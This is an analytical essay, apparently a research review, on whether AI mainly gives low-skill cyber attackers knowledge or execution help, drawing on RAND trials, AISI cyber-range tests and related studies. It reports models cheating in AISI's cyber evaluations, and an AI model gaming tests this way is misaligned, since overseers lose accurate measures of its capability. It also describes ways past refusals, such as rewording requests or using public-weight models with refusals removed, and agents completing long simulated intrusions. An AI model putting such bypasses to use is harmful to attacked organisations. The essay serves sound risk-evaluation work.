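# Whether AI helps low-skill cyber attackers mainly with knowledge or with execution, and how to measure it

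## What low-skill attackers lack and what AI could supply

A low-skill cyber attacker is someone who cannot break into a computer system without other people's tools or step-by-step help. The older slang term is "script kiddie", for a person who runs a downloaded script (a short program) with little idea of how it works, and underground forums have shortened this to "skid". Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, policymakers and engineers have had to consider whether AI models could let such people do what used to take real skill, either by teaching them what they do not know or by doing some or all of the work for them. Anyone deciding what to restrict would need to control chatbot answers if the danger lies mainly in explanations, but focus first on the software that lets a model run commands if it lies mainly in execution.

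Unskilled attackers could get help before AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes computer crime in the 1980s and early 1990s as the work of a small and fairly skilled group who built their own tools. The web brought in more people, and the younger ones began with tools that others had written and that they barely understood. Then people started to sell tools, which were hard to use, so a trade also developed in helping buyers configure and operate them. WebAttacker, a kit on sale from 2006, came with technical support. Producers eventually found it more profitable to sell access to a working tool together with the labour that keeps it running, an arrangement known as cybercrime-as-a-service.

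That trade in assistance is early evidence, and it suggests that the buyers lacked more than information about tools. They already had the tool and presumably knew what it was for, but they paid again because they could not get it to work. The evidence is limited, since people also pay for help to save time.

Skilled attackers also use other people's tools. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) describes professionals who use existing tools wherever they can and build a new one only when nothing available can be adapted, because building takes a lot of work. A core part of their competence is knowing when a tool fits, how to use it and how to customise it. A beginner may well have the same tools, but lacks the judgement to choose the right one and the ability to alter it when it fails.

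AI has apparently given low-skill attackers on open forums little so far that they did not already have. Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for discussion of AI, found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and coded about 3,200 of them by hand. Low-skill members found AI coding tools of little use compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation, while people who could program saved some time. In a further sample, running to July 2026, large numbers of forum members took up Anthropic's model Claude for ordinary programming. The sample also contained many complaints from beginners, which the researchers read as a sign that getting useful results still takes expertise.

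These forums are open to anyone, so a person with a profitable method has reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real gain would have produced a market in guides and adapted tools, as earlier gains did, and they found no such market for the technical side of the business. This reply is fair for anything people can sell, but weaker for an attacker who gets help from a chatbot in private. A chatbot that could get a tool working would remove the need for a paid assistant, which is one of the traces the researchers were looking for.

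### Knowing how, and getting it to work

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Ryle wrote that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Similarly, a beginner can learn in a minute that a certain class of flaw exists in websites and what attackers gain from it, but this may not be enough to recognise the flaw in a site that looks unlike any textbook example.

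Philosophers dispute whether knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts. Intellectualists hold that it is knowledge of facts, grasped in a practical way. In Carlotta Pavese's version, this practical grasp resembles a computer program in that it breaks a task into the smallest operations the system can already execute. Whether or not intellectualists are right, if instructions can be broken into steps a beginner can already do, words alone may be enough for the beginner to complete the task. A textbook has to fix its level of detail in advance, but a reader who gets stuck can keep asking a chatbot for smaller steps. This is probably the best argument that explanation could supply most of what low-skill attackers lack.

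The argument that AI explanations cannot supply everything an attacker lacks rests on tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, holds that written instructions usually depend on tacit knowledge, because someone has to interpret them and adapt them to real conditions, and that people acquire it by working beside someone more experienced. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, points out that engineers pass on much of the detailed knowledge needed to run an industrial control system without ever writing it down. Intelligence of this kind was the main expense of Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Beginners do not attempt attacks like Stuxnet, and much of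 what they need is already on the web. Still, a model trained on text cannot explain what nobody wrote down, although a system that can run commands and read the results has another way to find it out.

Getting a step to work is an event on a particular machine on a particular day, which makes it different from both kinds of knowing. A competent person can fail because the machine is misconfigured, and someone with no competence can succeed by luck or because another party did the step for them. Attackers need the step to work, and it makes no difference to the victim whether anyone involved knows how to do it.

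### Four kinds of help

Suppose a woman has downloaded a script that copies the photographs from her website into a backup folder every night. It runs on her laptop, but when she moves it to a rented server, which she has never used before, it stops with an error message.

She might ask a chatbot why a program that runs on one computer can fail on another. She would learn that programs rely on other software, that servers differ in what they have installed, and that she should check versions and permissions first. This kind of help is **explanation**. It covers what a technique is, when it applies and what to try next, but does not itself change anything on the server.

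She might instead paste in the error message. The reply identifies a missing component and gives her the command to install it. She runs the command, gets a different error and pastes that in. After the third exchange, the backup runs. This is **debugging**, which means diagnosing and fixing a step that the user has tried without success.

She could also give up on the downloaded script, describe the server and what she wants, and receive a new script that she then runs herself. This is **tool-writing**. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum member who got this kind of help with a harmless task. He wanted a list of subject lines from his email, tried ten scripts from the web without getting what he wanted, and then got one from ChatGPT that worked the first time. But the exchange also relied on his own ability to tell that the ten scripts fell short and to specify what he needed.

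Finally, with **delegation**, she gives an AI agent access to the server and asks for a nightly backup. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue without a prompt for each step. She supplies the goal, and the agent chooses and runs the steps. She may never learn that there was an error.

Execution help, as opposed to explanation, consists of debugging, tool-writing and delegation. Debugging fits this group less neatly because it also provides information. The woman was told that a component was missing and given the line that installs it. Anyone could have looked that up, and if she understands the diagnosis, she will fix the next server herself. But the information was fitted to one machine after a failed attempt, and she could use it without understanding it. If she only copies the line, she has a working backup and has learned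 nothing. The transcript would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether she learned to make the repair or only got it done.

Grouping debugging with execution is therefore a choice, based on the fact that debugging immediately produces a working step. Someone who grouped it with knowledge could read the same data and conclude that knowledge matters more, so it is safer to count debugging separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluations measure information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. It also holds that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting support, and remain constrained by expertise and physical execution. Laboratory work has to be done by hand, but much of an intrusion consists of typed commands, which an agent can issue as well as a person can.

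Debugging also requires some basic skill. Another forum member in the same study warned that a user without a basic grasp of code will not know which part broke, and will have trouble even asking a model to fix it. He wrote this in 2024, when users usually had to copy code and error messages back and forth by hand. An agent that reads the errors itself requires much less skill from the user, but the user is then delegating the debugging to it.

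### Uplift and the attack chain

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group achieves with AI and what they would achieve with everything except AI. In the second case, called the counterfactual, they still have search engines, forums, free downloads and tools for sale. A model therefore gives its user very little if it writes a program that anyone could have downloaded in a minute.

There are two common ways to state the size of the change. One subtracts. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, compared novices who had code from mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet, and found that the first group got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The other way divides. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as

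efficacy uplift = expected probability of attack success with AI ÷ expected probability of attack success at baseline

Ratios and percentage-point gains can rank the same results in opposite order. Suppose a beginner's chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, and a more practised attacker's rises from 40% to 60%. The beginner's ratio is 3 and the practised attacker's is 1.5, but the beginner gains 2 percentage points and the practised attacker gains 20. Ratios make help to the least skilled look dramatic because their baseline is close to zero, and the ratio is undefined when the baseline is exactly zero. Anyone who reports either figure should also report the baseline.

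Both figures measure the outcome of an attempt, not the number of attempts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes "capability uplift", where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", where attacks grow in scale and speed. If an attacker's chance of success per target stays at 1% but they can now try a thousand targets instead of ten, their expected number of successes rises a hundredfold while their efficacy uplift is still 1.

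An attack is also more than one act. An attack chain is the ordered series of steps from choosing a target to the final harm, each of which must succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious program), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, such as taking data out. If *p*₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later *p* is the chance of completing that step once the earlier ones have succeeded, then

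P(complete attack) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Some invented numbers show how the product behaves over five steps.

| Invented case | Chance of completing all five steps | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: every step at 0.6 | 8% | | |
| AI helps with the first step only: 0.9, the rest at 0.6 | 12% | 4 points | 1.5 |
| AI helps with every step: all at 0.8 | 33% | 25 points | 4.2 |

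The comparison somewhat favors the last row, because that attacker receives more help in total. If the 0.3 added to the first step were instead split equally among all five, completion would be about 12.5%, barely above the middle row's 12%. Even perfect help with the first step, a probability of 1, would raise the middle row's completion only to 13%, because the other four steps would remain as hard as they were. This limit is the same whichever single step is assisted.

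Real attack chains are unlikely to have five equally hard steps. A bottleneck is the step that stops most attackers of a given skill. If an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing the fifth, the chance of completing the whole chain is 6.6%. Perfect help with all four easy steps raises this to 10%, while raising the chance of completing the hard step alone to 50% gives 33%. A study that measured help only on the four easy steps could find improvement on every one of them and miss the step where help makes the most difference.

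The bottleneck in an attack is hard to identify. Rodriguez and colleagues define it as a stage with significant hurdles for the attacker, and they compare stages by time, effort, knowledge and scalability. They worked from detailed timelines of real breaches and from experts' estimates of what each phase of past attacks had required, and they concede that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. Their material also leans towards state-backed groups and famous incidents, so the stage that demanded the most from those attackers may not be the one where a beginner gives up.

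Debugging matters especially because it turns a failure into another try. If an attacker with a 0.6 chance at each of five steps gets a second, independent try whenever a step fails, the chance of passing each step rises to 0.84, and the chance of completing all five rises to 42%. But a beginner who cannot tell what went wrong will mostly run the same command again and fail in the same way, so the second try is not independent and helps little unless someone or something changes what they try. On a live target, each failed attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice.

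### What each answer predicts

If knowledge is the bottleneck, unskilled attackers fail because they do not know what to do, and telling them should be enough. Gains from AI should appear early in the attack chain, where a beginner does not know how to start. A chatbot should help nearly as much as an agent. The gains should also last after the AI is taken away, because the person still knows what it explained.

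If execution is the bottleneck, unskilled attackers already know roughly what to do, or can find out, but fail when a step doesn't work. AI should then help them finish late steps that they would otherwise never complete. An agent should help much more than a chatbot, and when attackers lose access to the agent, their performance should return to about its earlier level.

None of these signs is unambiguous by itself. Comparing early and late steps, for example, has two problems. A person who fails at the second step never attempts the fifth, so the people who reach late steps are a selected group, and a trial in which hardly anyone gets that far provides little evidence about those steps. Attackers can also lack knowledge at late steps, as when someone who has got into a system doesn't know what is worth taking.

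Comparing chatbots with agents has a different weakness, because an agent supplies knowledge as well as labour. It chooses the next step, which a user who lacks knowledge cannot do, and the user does not have to work out what to ask. If novices do better with an agent than with a chatbot, the obstacle may have been execution, or it may have been not knowing what to ask. Giving the agent to people who already know the steps would help separate these explanations. If it improves their results as much as it improves novices' results, not knowing what to ask was probably a small part of the problem.

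Persistence looks like the best sign of the three, but using it requires care about what exactly remains. A script that a model wrote last week will keep working after the attacker's subscription lapses, until the target changes, so a gain can last even if the attacker has learned nothing. Execution help may also leave some skill behind, because a person who repairs twenty failed steps with a model's help has had twenty rounds of practice, which is how people are supposed to acquire tacit knowledge.

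*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) hints that people may learn from an AI that carries out tasks for them. This small study centred on one novice who used an agentic AI tool on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking tasks solved by retrieving a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Afterwards the novice could reportedly do beginner-level tasks alone, but might still need help with advanced techniques. One person's experience is weak evidence, and the tool explained its steps as it went, which an attacker in a hurry may not want. Still, it means that lasting gains would not prove that the AI helped by explaining. Testing what a person has retained would require a new task on an unfamiliar system, without access to the AI or scripts from earlier sessions.

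## The RAND trial with chatbots and its repeat with AI agents

One novice's progress cannot show how much AI added, because nobody knows how far the same person would have got without it. A randomised controlled trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the group without AI shows roughly how the other group would have done without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, commissioned such a trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute, to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Meta had run a trial in 2024 as part of its CyberSecEval 3 tests, in which 62 of its employees attempted hacking challenges first without a model and then with Llama 3 405B. It found no significant uplift.

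### Eight hours with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND gave half of them access to AI tools and put the other half in control groups without AI. Some participants were novices, while others were "technical", a tier that included people with some background in cybersecurity. Their tasks covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use against a system. RAND measured whether participants completed three end-to-end attack chains of differing difficulty. Each chain contained a series of questions, so a participant could make progress without finishing.

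The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours, according to RAND's follow-up to the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They had to run the commands themselves, so the trial tests the combined effect of help with explanation, debugging and tool-writing, but not delegation to the AI.

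Across the skill tiers, access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain, so the gaps could plausibly be due to chance. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. With about 78 people in each half of the trial, only gaps of roughly 20 points or more are reliably detectable. Novices were only part of each half, so a real 18-point effect among them could easily not be statistically significant.

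The results for the harder chains are firmer, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI. If none of 78 people with a chatbot had finished a chain, the true completion rate for people like them would very probably be below 4%. A few may have succeeded, so the ceiling is somewhat higher, but the chatbots of 2025 cannot have added many percentage points to anyone's chance of completing a hard chain in a day. The relative effect is uncertain because the baseline is so close to zero that the same data would fit either no uplift or a tripling of the completion rate.

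The time limit probably affected these figures too. A novice who needs 15 hours to complete the easiest chain alone would count as a failure in the control group. If AI made the same novice 2.2 times faster, the work would take just under seven hours and count as a success. Some of the 18 points may therefore reflect saved time, which matters less to a criminal without a deadline. The limit could also hide gains. If a novice could complete a hard chain in 20 hours with AI but could never complete it alone, the trial would record a failure in both cases.

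In the trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither gain was statistically significant, and both describe only the people who finished. If AI helps some weaker novices finish, they are likely to be slow, which makes the AI group look slower than if the same people had finished in both groups. The true gain for any one novice may be larger than 2.2, or there may be no gain and the few finishers with AI happened to be quick. Even with no change in the chance of success, faster work would still bring throughput uplift, because an attacker could try more targets.

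Refusals held some participants back. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people, or about one in five of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. This is realistic for someone who opens an account with a commercial chatbot, but less so for someone who has spent weeks learning which wordings a model accepts, or who removes the refusals from a model with public weights. The same models would probably have given those people more help, but the trial can't show how much more.

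### Onboarding and execution

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some combination of foundational skills and motivation to continue through the chain. They contrast it with an "execution" boost, which raises performance across all the tasks.

These terms describe where along the chain a gain appears, not what the chatbot did to produce it. Beginners often spend their first hour on software that will not install or a connection that will not open. A chatbot that fixes a failed installation is debugging, even though the gain appears at the start. An onboarding gain could therefore come entirely from debugging and tool-writing, which count as execution help in the wider sense.

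The gain from AI can also look largest at the start when AI helps equally at every step. Suppose a novice working alone passes each step of a chain with probability 0.3, and AI raises this to 0.45. The table gives the share of novices, with and without AI, who would get past each step.

| Invented case | Without AI | With AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past step 1 | 30% | 45% | 15 |
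| Past step 2 | 9% | 20% | 11 |
| Past step 3 | 2.7% | 9.1% | 6.4 |
| Past step 4 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 3.3 |

The gap shrinks at every step even though AI helps equally at each one. If the chance of passing a step is *p* without AI and *q* with it, the gap after *k* steps is *q*ᵏ − *p*ᵏ. After two steps this equals (*q* − *p*)(*q* + *p*), which is smaller than the gap after one step whenever *p* + *q* is below 1, as it is in chains where most people fail most steps. Few people reach the later steps of such chains. With 40 novices in each group, about eight with AI and four without would attempt the third step, and about four with AI and one without would attempt the last, which is far too few to tell a pass rate of 45% from one of 30%.

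The easiest chain is a better test of a real onboarding effect, because when steps are easy, equal help at every step makes the gap widen at first. If the chance of completing each step is 0.6 without AI and 0.8 with it, the gap grows from 20 percentage points after one step to 28 after two and about 30 after three. If the novices' gain on an easy chain was instead largest at the first question and shrank from there, equal help would be a poor explanation, and the chatbot probably did matter most at the beginning.

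However, if AI helped only with the opening of that chain, it must have had a very large effect there to produce the 18-point gain in finishing. Novices who needed AI to get through the opening would have had to do the rest by themselves. If half of them managed it, AI must have raised the share who got through the opening by 36 points. That is possible, but a chatbot that also helped with later steps could have produced the same gain with a smaller effect on the opening. The gain may also be partly luck, in which case a smaller effect would explain it.

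Comparing pass rates only among people who reached a later step would not settle this, because AI changes who reaches it. Suppose that, in a group of 40 novices, 10 strong ones pass the first step without AI, and that with AI 10 weaker ones pass too. At the second step, strong novices pass half the time and weaker ones a fifth of the time, with or without AI. The second-step pass rate would then be 50% in the control group and 35% in the AI group, so AI would appear to do harm when it had no effect at that step. The same bias would hide a modest amount of real help.

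Motivation could also explain the AI group's gain. A beginner who succeeds early may keep working all afternoon, while one stuck on the first question may give up after an hour. If motivation was the cause, the AI group should have made more attempts and stopped later, and encouragement from a person with no technical knowledge should have helped nearly as much as AI. If the cause was knowledge, participants should keep the gain when they no longer have AI.

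Outside a trial, more motivation would add little for a criminal who expects money and so already has a reason to persist, but it could matter a good deal for someone who is just curious and would otherwise have lost interest. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that security teams prepare for attackers who persist longer.

Refusals could also have contributed to the pattern. Requests for working attack code tend to come after the opening steps, so if the models refused those requests more often than requests to explain general ideas, they would have helped most at the start regardless of what the novices lacked. A breakdown of refusals by question would show whether this happened.

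The early gain is therefore only weak evidence that novices mainly lacked knowledge. But it does count against the simplest version of the execution view, that beginners know how to start and AI only helps them finish. Novices without AI seem to have failed the first questions often enough for a chatbot to improve their results there.

### The same challenges with an agent

For the repeat, which RAND published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that almost none of the human participants had solved. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only a little, to work around hung processes. They conclude that people without cyber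 expertise can now solve these challenges, provided they can install Claude Code.

The agents did far better than the chatbots, but the ability to run commands may not explain the whole difference. RAND also used newer models in the second study and had researchers at the keyboard instead of novices.

| Who used the AI, and how | Models of 2025 | Models of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a chatbot | RAND's trial | |
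| Novices with an agent | | |
| Researchers with an agent | | RAND's repeat |

Filling the empty cells would provide the evidence on execution. If novices using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot could also finish the harder chains, better advice and better code would explain most of the change, and the ability to run commands would explain little. If they still failed while novices with the agent succeeded, the obstacle would be carrying out the steps or deciding which step to ask about. Testing an agent that runs on the models of 2025 would also show whether RAND's novices struggled because the models were weak or because they had to carry out the steps themselves.

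A test without a novice group can show that a task no longer requires a skilled person. An agent that solves a challenge from a prompt with no technical content must supply that content itself, so a user's ignorance of attack techniques need not prevent success on that challenge. This doesn't show that ignorance was never the bottleneck, because the agent supplied the knowledge the user lacked.

Such a test cannot give an uplift figure, because it does not measure what novices achieve with the tool. The earlier trial provides a baseline. People without AI almost never finished the harder chains, so if some share of novices could get the agent to finish them, nearly all of that share would be uplift. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of novices can install the agent, 80% of those can state the goal well enough, and the agent then succeeds in 80% of cases without a stall or refusal that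 the novice can't handle. About 45% would complete a chain that hardly anyone could complete before. For the gain to fall to 18 points, more than 40% of the people who reached each of the three steps would have to fail it. A trial with novices would probably find a large effect on these challenges, even if many of them had trouble with the software.

The human work that remains is small but deserves attention, because a novice may get it wrong. To work around a hung process, someone has to notice that the agent has stopped and is not merely slow, and then intervene. RAND's researchers could tell the difference, but a novice might wait an hour for nothing or interrupt a run that was about to succeed. Installation is also a hurdle for some people, although Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with it. The chatbot would then be providing debugging help so that the person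 could delegate work to the agent. If a trial counted only the final result, the benefit of that help would be wrongly attributed to the agent.

Other evidence also suggests that results from capable operators do not automatically apply to novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day capture-the-flag contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used agentic AI and 958 did not. Experienced teams with AI gained a good deal, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the results do not establish that AI held the weaker ones back, but they are a reason not to assume that novices would match RAND's researchers.

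*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* tested a human novice on a rebuilt version of an earlier contest, using the results of the contest's 29 participants as the benchmark. But the work took almost a year and began with an introduction and set-up phase, which gave the novice a much easier start than an eight-hour trial allows.

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. At least one run was therefore not a fresh attempt, so the agent's times and costs may be less reliable. Anyone who repeats the test should restore each target to its original state between runs. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that if an organisation only partly cleans up after a break-in, an agent may be able to continue from where the last attacker stopped.

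How the agent succeeded also matters. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by breaking the rules has not necessarily shown the skill the challenge was meant to test, so someone has to read the records of what it did. An attacker would not care how the agent got in, but could not use a shortcut that exists only in a test environment.

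RAND's argument is weakest in the step from challenges to real systems. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", because Claude Code can write and run on demand the attack code that script kiddies used to need from better programmers. But novices without an agent can still download attack code for free, so the agent adds most where no ready-made code exists or where existing code must be adapted to work on the target machine.

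Practice targets also lack active defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limits of capture-the-flag tests. An agent loses no marks for noisy attempts on a passive target, however many it makes. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with active defenders, but note that these cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders have AI too, and a test of attack alone doesn't measure how much it helps them.

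### Simulated networks without defenders

AISI's own tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack through many connected steps. These are closer to a real intrusion than separate challenges are. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The following month, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported a success rate of six in ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three in ten. Mythos Preview also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial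 control system that no model had solved before.

In RAND's trial, people with chatbots mostly gained at the beginning of a chain, whereas the agent in AISI's test completed an average of 22 steps, about two-thirds of a long chain, without human help. However, AISI's test had no human participants, and it started the model inside a small, weakly defended network. An attacker who cannot get into a network would still need help with that step, which AISI did not test.

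In December 2026 two OpenAI models solved a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no route its designers had deliberately left open. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave the models only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

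Low-skill attackers have long needed someone else to repair their tools, and here the software repaired them without the user's help. But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

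Most importantly, the range had automated protection on its machines but no security operations centre, the team that watches a network for intruders, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The NCSC expects such attacks would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, but detection helps only if the defenders respond in time.

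AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but in remarks that Mathur quotes, it said an attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any team that was watching. A low-skill attacker would also have to find a model without effective safeguards. That obstacle may not last long, since AISI found in mid-2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a defender noticed the intrusion and began shutting off access, a low-skill attacker using such a model could contribute little, so the outcome would depend on whether the agent could adapt faster than the defender.

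## Three studies of code, comprehension and agents

RAND's chatbot trial measured the combined effect of explanation, debugging and tool-writing. Three other studies come closer to isolating one kind of help. One gave novices code that a model had written, another let people ask a model about a program they could not run, and the third compared contest teams that used AI agents with teams that did not. In the first two, weaker participants gained most. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, emphasized elite teams' gains.

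### Code written by a model

Che and colleagues built eight tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically attempt. The tasks cover five of the tactics in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by the non-profit MITRE. Each task is a series of steps that experts checked for feasibility. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet.

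The group with code completed an average of 0.88 more steps (interval 0.16 to 1.71) and led in seven of the eight tasks. If code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, one group or the other would lead in at least seven of the eight about 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that code helped.

A second analysis estimated the effect for each task separately and then pooled the eight estimates. It gave a 0.59 chance that a randomly chosen attempt with code gets further than a randomly chosen attempt without it. The interval, from 0.46 to 0.72, includes 0.5, which would mean no difference. This doesn't contradict the first result, because each task had only about six attempts per group and the separate estimates were therefore rough. The first analysis is more precise because it used all 101 attempts together, but its interval is reliable only if the calculation allowed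 for the same person making two or three attempts. The evidence that code helped is fairly good for these eight tasks but weak for any others.

An average gain in steps also does not show how many attackers succeeded, because an attacker who stops at the fourth step instead of the third has still failed.

The comparison group could download scripts for free, so the AI-written code apparently beat whatever novices could find. This seems to conflict with the view of the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied, who found AI coding tools of little use compared with ready-made scripts. Both findings could be right. The forum members may already have known which scripts worked, so AI-written code would save them little. A novice in a trial has to find a script, judge whether it fits and adapt it, and code written for the task saves that work.

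Che and colleagues also tested the code of ten models and found that most produced functionally complete programs. The novices' remaining difficulties may therefore have come less from the code than from other steps, such as running it in the right place and understanding the output. A third group, given the code and a chatbot to fix errors, would show how much help with debugging adds to having the tool written for them.

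Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be due to chance, which weakens it as evidence that AI helps the weakest most. Suppose that half of the variation in scores comes from luck on the day, and that researchers rank people by how they did without AI. Many of the low scorers will have been unlucky, and many of the high scorers lucky, so on the next task the gap between them would shrink by half on average, even without any help. This effect is called regression to the mean, and ranking people by a separate test of skill would avoid it.

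### Explanations of a program that nobody could run

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, which lacks most of the names and comments that made the original code readable. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people do this. The researchers recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, and gave everyone two programs of similar size and difficulty, each with weaknesses that would let an attacker read a protected file. Each participant studied one program, chosen at random, with AI and the other without.

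Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could get the protected file. They could not run the programs and did not have to break into anything, so the task involved almost no execution. This makes the study a much cleaner test of explanation than RAND's trial. The AI could summarise code, suggest names for its parts, identify standard algorithms, look for flaws and answer questions in a chat.

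Two researchers graded each write-up from 0 to 8. The "understanding rate" is this score divided by the minutes spent. With AI, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. The experts' rate did not change significantly. The rate for novices with AI was not significantly lower than the rate for experts, whether or not the experts used AI.

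The paper also gives a rate of 0.06 for novices without AI, which would make the gain much smaller. That figure is probably an average over both conditions, because the scores reported alongside it, 3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts, match the averages over all sessions.

A larger concern is that five of the 16 points available across the two programs were for naming a standard algorithm, such as a common method of encryption. AI chose a correct name for 85% of the functions (self-contained pieces of code) that implemented known algorithms, compared with 66% for people, but it did no better than people on the other functions. A novice could therefore earn several points by copying the AI's names, without being able to explain how the algorithms worked.

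That would still be useful help. One novice said the AI recognised two standard algorithms almost instantly, which left more time for the interesting parts. But such algorithms are already publicly documented. The AI helped less with code specific to the programs, and experts who used it spent at least three times as long on two custom functions as experts without it.

Dividing by time causes another problem, because people can raise their rate by stopping early. A novice who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.1 points per minute, which is higher than the 0.08 of an expert who scores 6 points in 75 minutes and is much closer to a working attack. Anyone who wants to know whether explanation lets novices solve problems they otherwise could not should look at scores separately from times.

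Results also varied widely among novices, which the averages don't show. Basque and colleagues compared the ten people with the highest understanding rates when using AI with the ten who had the lowest. Novices made up five of the top ten and nine of the bottom ten. The two groups made similar numbers of requests, but the top ten made fewer repeated requests about the same function, and nine of them mostly finished asking about a function on their first visit to it. This may mean that asking early works better, or that people who understand an answer have no need to ask again.

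#### The cost of a false lead

Three participants described a memory flaw that did not exist. In each case, the AI had suggested the flaw when the participant asked it to look for flaws. These participants spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. People who used the flaw-finding feature more scored lower. The feature may have misled them, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

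The paper found misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 write-ups, and ten of those came from people working without AI. AI therefore did not make mistaken write-ups more common overall, although only people with AI described entirely invented flaws. The paper doesn't support the claim in EURECOM's summary of the study that AI suggestions sent people after false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions.

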